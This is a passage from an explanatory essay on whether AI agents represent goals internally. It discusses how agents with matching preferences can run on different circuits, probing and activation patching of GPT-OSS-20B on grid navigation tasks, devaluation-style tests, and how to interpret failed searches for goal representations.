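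The researchers fitted the full model to 298 agents, including some added because they had trained with a distracting second object, and used the same 57 fitted numbers for all of them. When they fitted it only to agents with one goal, it predicted the preferences of agents with two goals more accurately than the alternatives they tried. However, a version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so the order explains little of the overall variation. Each agent had only one random seed, and all of them used the same type of network and training algorithm.

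### Why coherent preferences don't identify a circuit

Two very different agents can have identical preferences. Suppose one agent looks up a value of 2.5 for the red cross and 2 for the red diamond, chooses between them at random with probabilities based on these values, and plans a route to its choice. Another agent has a reflex for approaching each object, with strengths of 2.5 and 2, and the two reflexes compete for control. If they compete in the simplest way, the chance of going to the cross is

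$$\frac{e^{2.5}}{e^{2.5}+e^{2}}=\sigma(0.5)\approx0.62$$

in both agents. No number of choices between objects in plain view could tell them apart. The ten numbers are likewise part of the researchers' description of the behaviour, and nobody has found them inside a network.

The preferences can still help test a circuit. If a circuit supposedly stores the value of crosses, weakening it should lower the score of every cross, including green ones the agent has never seen, without changing the order of the other objects. If weakening the circuit lowers only the red cross's score, the circuit is more likely a reflex for that object. If weakening it makes the agent worse at reaching everything, the circuit is probably used for reaching objects in general.

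### Readable information and used information

A goal representation has to influence the agent's actions, and showing this is harder than showing that the agent contains information about the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* illustrates the difference. The researchers prompted GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square in text grids, without training it on the task.

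Probes were trained on the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason, to predict what each square contained. On 11×11 grids, a small nonlinear probe was right for 75.7% of squares and a linear one for 39.1%. The nonlinear probe identified the goal square 83% to 99% of the time, depending on grid size, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its single best guess was on average less than two squares from the goal.

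The model's moves were optimal on these decoded maps 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded map. The researchers suggest that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This may be so, but some of these moves could be right on the decoded map by chance, since moving the goal a square or two from its real position makes some wrong moves right. Comparing the moves with maps whose errors were random would show how often this happens. The moves were also optimal on the real grid more often than on the decoded one, at about 87% on average.

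The patching test mentioned earlier checked whether the model used this information. The researchers moved either the agent or the goal so that no move was right in both versions of a grid, then copied the model's activity at four parts of the text from one version to the other. Copying any one of three layers did not change the model's action in any of 456 runs, but copying every layer at once did. As a control, they copied activity between grids with the same correct action, and the model's action stayed the same in all 144 runs.

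The single-layer test couldn't have shown that the model ignores the goal information in its layers. At every layer of a language model, information can pass from earlier words to later ones. If a patch changes the grid at layer 7, information about the original grid may already have reached later words through the layers below. Some of the patches may not have been able to work at all. The model has 24 layers, so if the researchers numbered them from 0, layer 23 is the last, and changing its output at a word in the prompt can't affect anything later in the text.

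The positions where the patches worked are more informative. The researchers report in their main account that copying every layer changed the action only at the grid itself or just before the model gave its answer. Copying at the end of the prompt did not change it, even though the probe had read the map so well there. The information was clearly present at that point, but the model apparently didn't depend on that copy and could get the information from the grid instead.

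The same study includes something close to a devaluation test. In one set of grids, the agent needed a key to open a door, and it collected the key every time. With the door removed, the key was useless, and the agent collected it in only 17% of runs. We would expect this large drop if the agent pursued the key only to open the door. But 75% of the wrong moves it did make were towards the key, which looks more like a reflex. In other grids with two equally short paths, it took the one with a useless key 67% of the time. A single agent can therefore show both goal-directed behaviour and reflexes towards the same object.

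### When sharing strengthens or weakens a goal claim

A shared circuit supports the claim that it represents a goal when its state differs for each target and the rest of the agent responds to that state in the same way. Each additional target makes other explanations, such as a separate set of reflexes for each target, less plausible. An agent trained with two keys could easily have learned two sets of reflexes, but an agent that handles 50 possible targets and unfamiliar walls would need a vast number of them, so a single planner with a changeable target becomes the simpler explanation. The support is stronger still if the circuit works for a target that the agent never trained on.

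Sharing weakens the claim that a circuit represents a goal when the shared part stays the same whatever the target is, or when it is equally important for a task with no destination, such as pacing along a wall. In both cases, the sharing has a good explanation that doesn't involve goals.

Some invented probabilities show how differently the tests bear on the question. Suppose a researcher thinks a circuit is equally likely to be a resettable goal or general machinery. Disabling it ruins both key tasks, which had a 90% chance of happening in either case, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. The researcher then copies its state from a blue run into a red one. Suppose this has a 70% chance of sending the agent to the blue key if the circuit holds a resettable goal, and a 5% chance if it is general machinery:

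| Result | Chance if it is a goal | Chance if it is general machinery | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling it ruins both tasks | 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 |
| The copied state sends the agent to the blue key | 70% | 5% | 14 to 1 for a goal |
| The copied state does not do this | 30% | 95% | About 3 to 1 against |

The exact odds depend on the assumptions, but if swaps often fail for technical reasons, a successful swap is much stronger evidence than a failed one. An agent could also have goals without sharing circuits across tasks. For example, the key-fetcher might have two complete planners, each with its own changeable target.

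### What a failed search means

Failing to find a compact representation of a goal is only weak evidence that an agent has no goal. The goal may be spread over many layers, as the information about the grid seems to be in GPT-OSS-20B. It may be encoded nonlinearly, so that the usual linear probes miss most of it. A preference may also arise from how the network's activity develops over time, like the Sokoban agent's preference for short paths, and then there is no stored value to find.

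The intervention may be too weak. Psychologists have the same problem with devaluation. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that goal-directed actions can look like habits when a test doesn't devalue the outcome enough. A person who still likes the food will keep working for it. Similarly, if a researcher's edit barely changes the key-fetcher's stored target, the agent will go to the old key even though its goal is resettable.

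But if every failed search can be explained away, the claim that an agent has a goal can't be tested. To check that the search can succeed, the researcher could build a key-fetching agent with a known target slot and a planner that reads it, train it on the same grids, and run the same probes and edits on it. If these methods reliably find the planted goal but find nothing in the ordinary agent, the failure is much stronger evidence that the ordinary agent doesn't represent a goal. It would be better to plant goals in several forms, including one spread across many units, because a method that finds a goal in a single slot could still miss the others.

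Behaviour can also count against the claim. Suppose the key-fetcher gets around unfamiliar walls when a red key is on the other side, but walks into the same walls when the key is blue. Poor navigation doesn't explain the difference. A shared planner with a changeable target should work for both colours, unless the agent fails to recognise the blue key or pass its position to the planner. The researcher can rule out those failures by writing the blue key's position directly into the supposed target slot. If the agent still walks into the walls, the two tasks probably don't share a planner that reads that slot.
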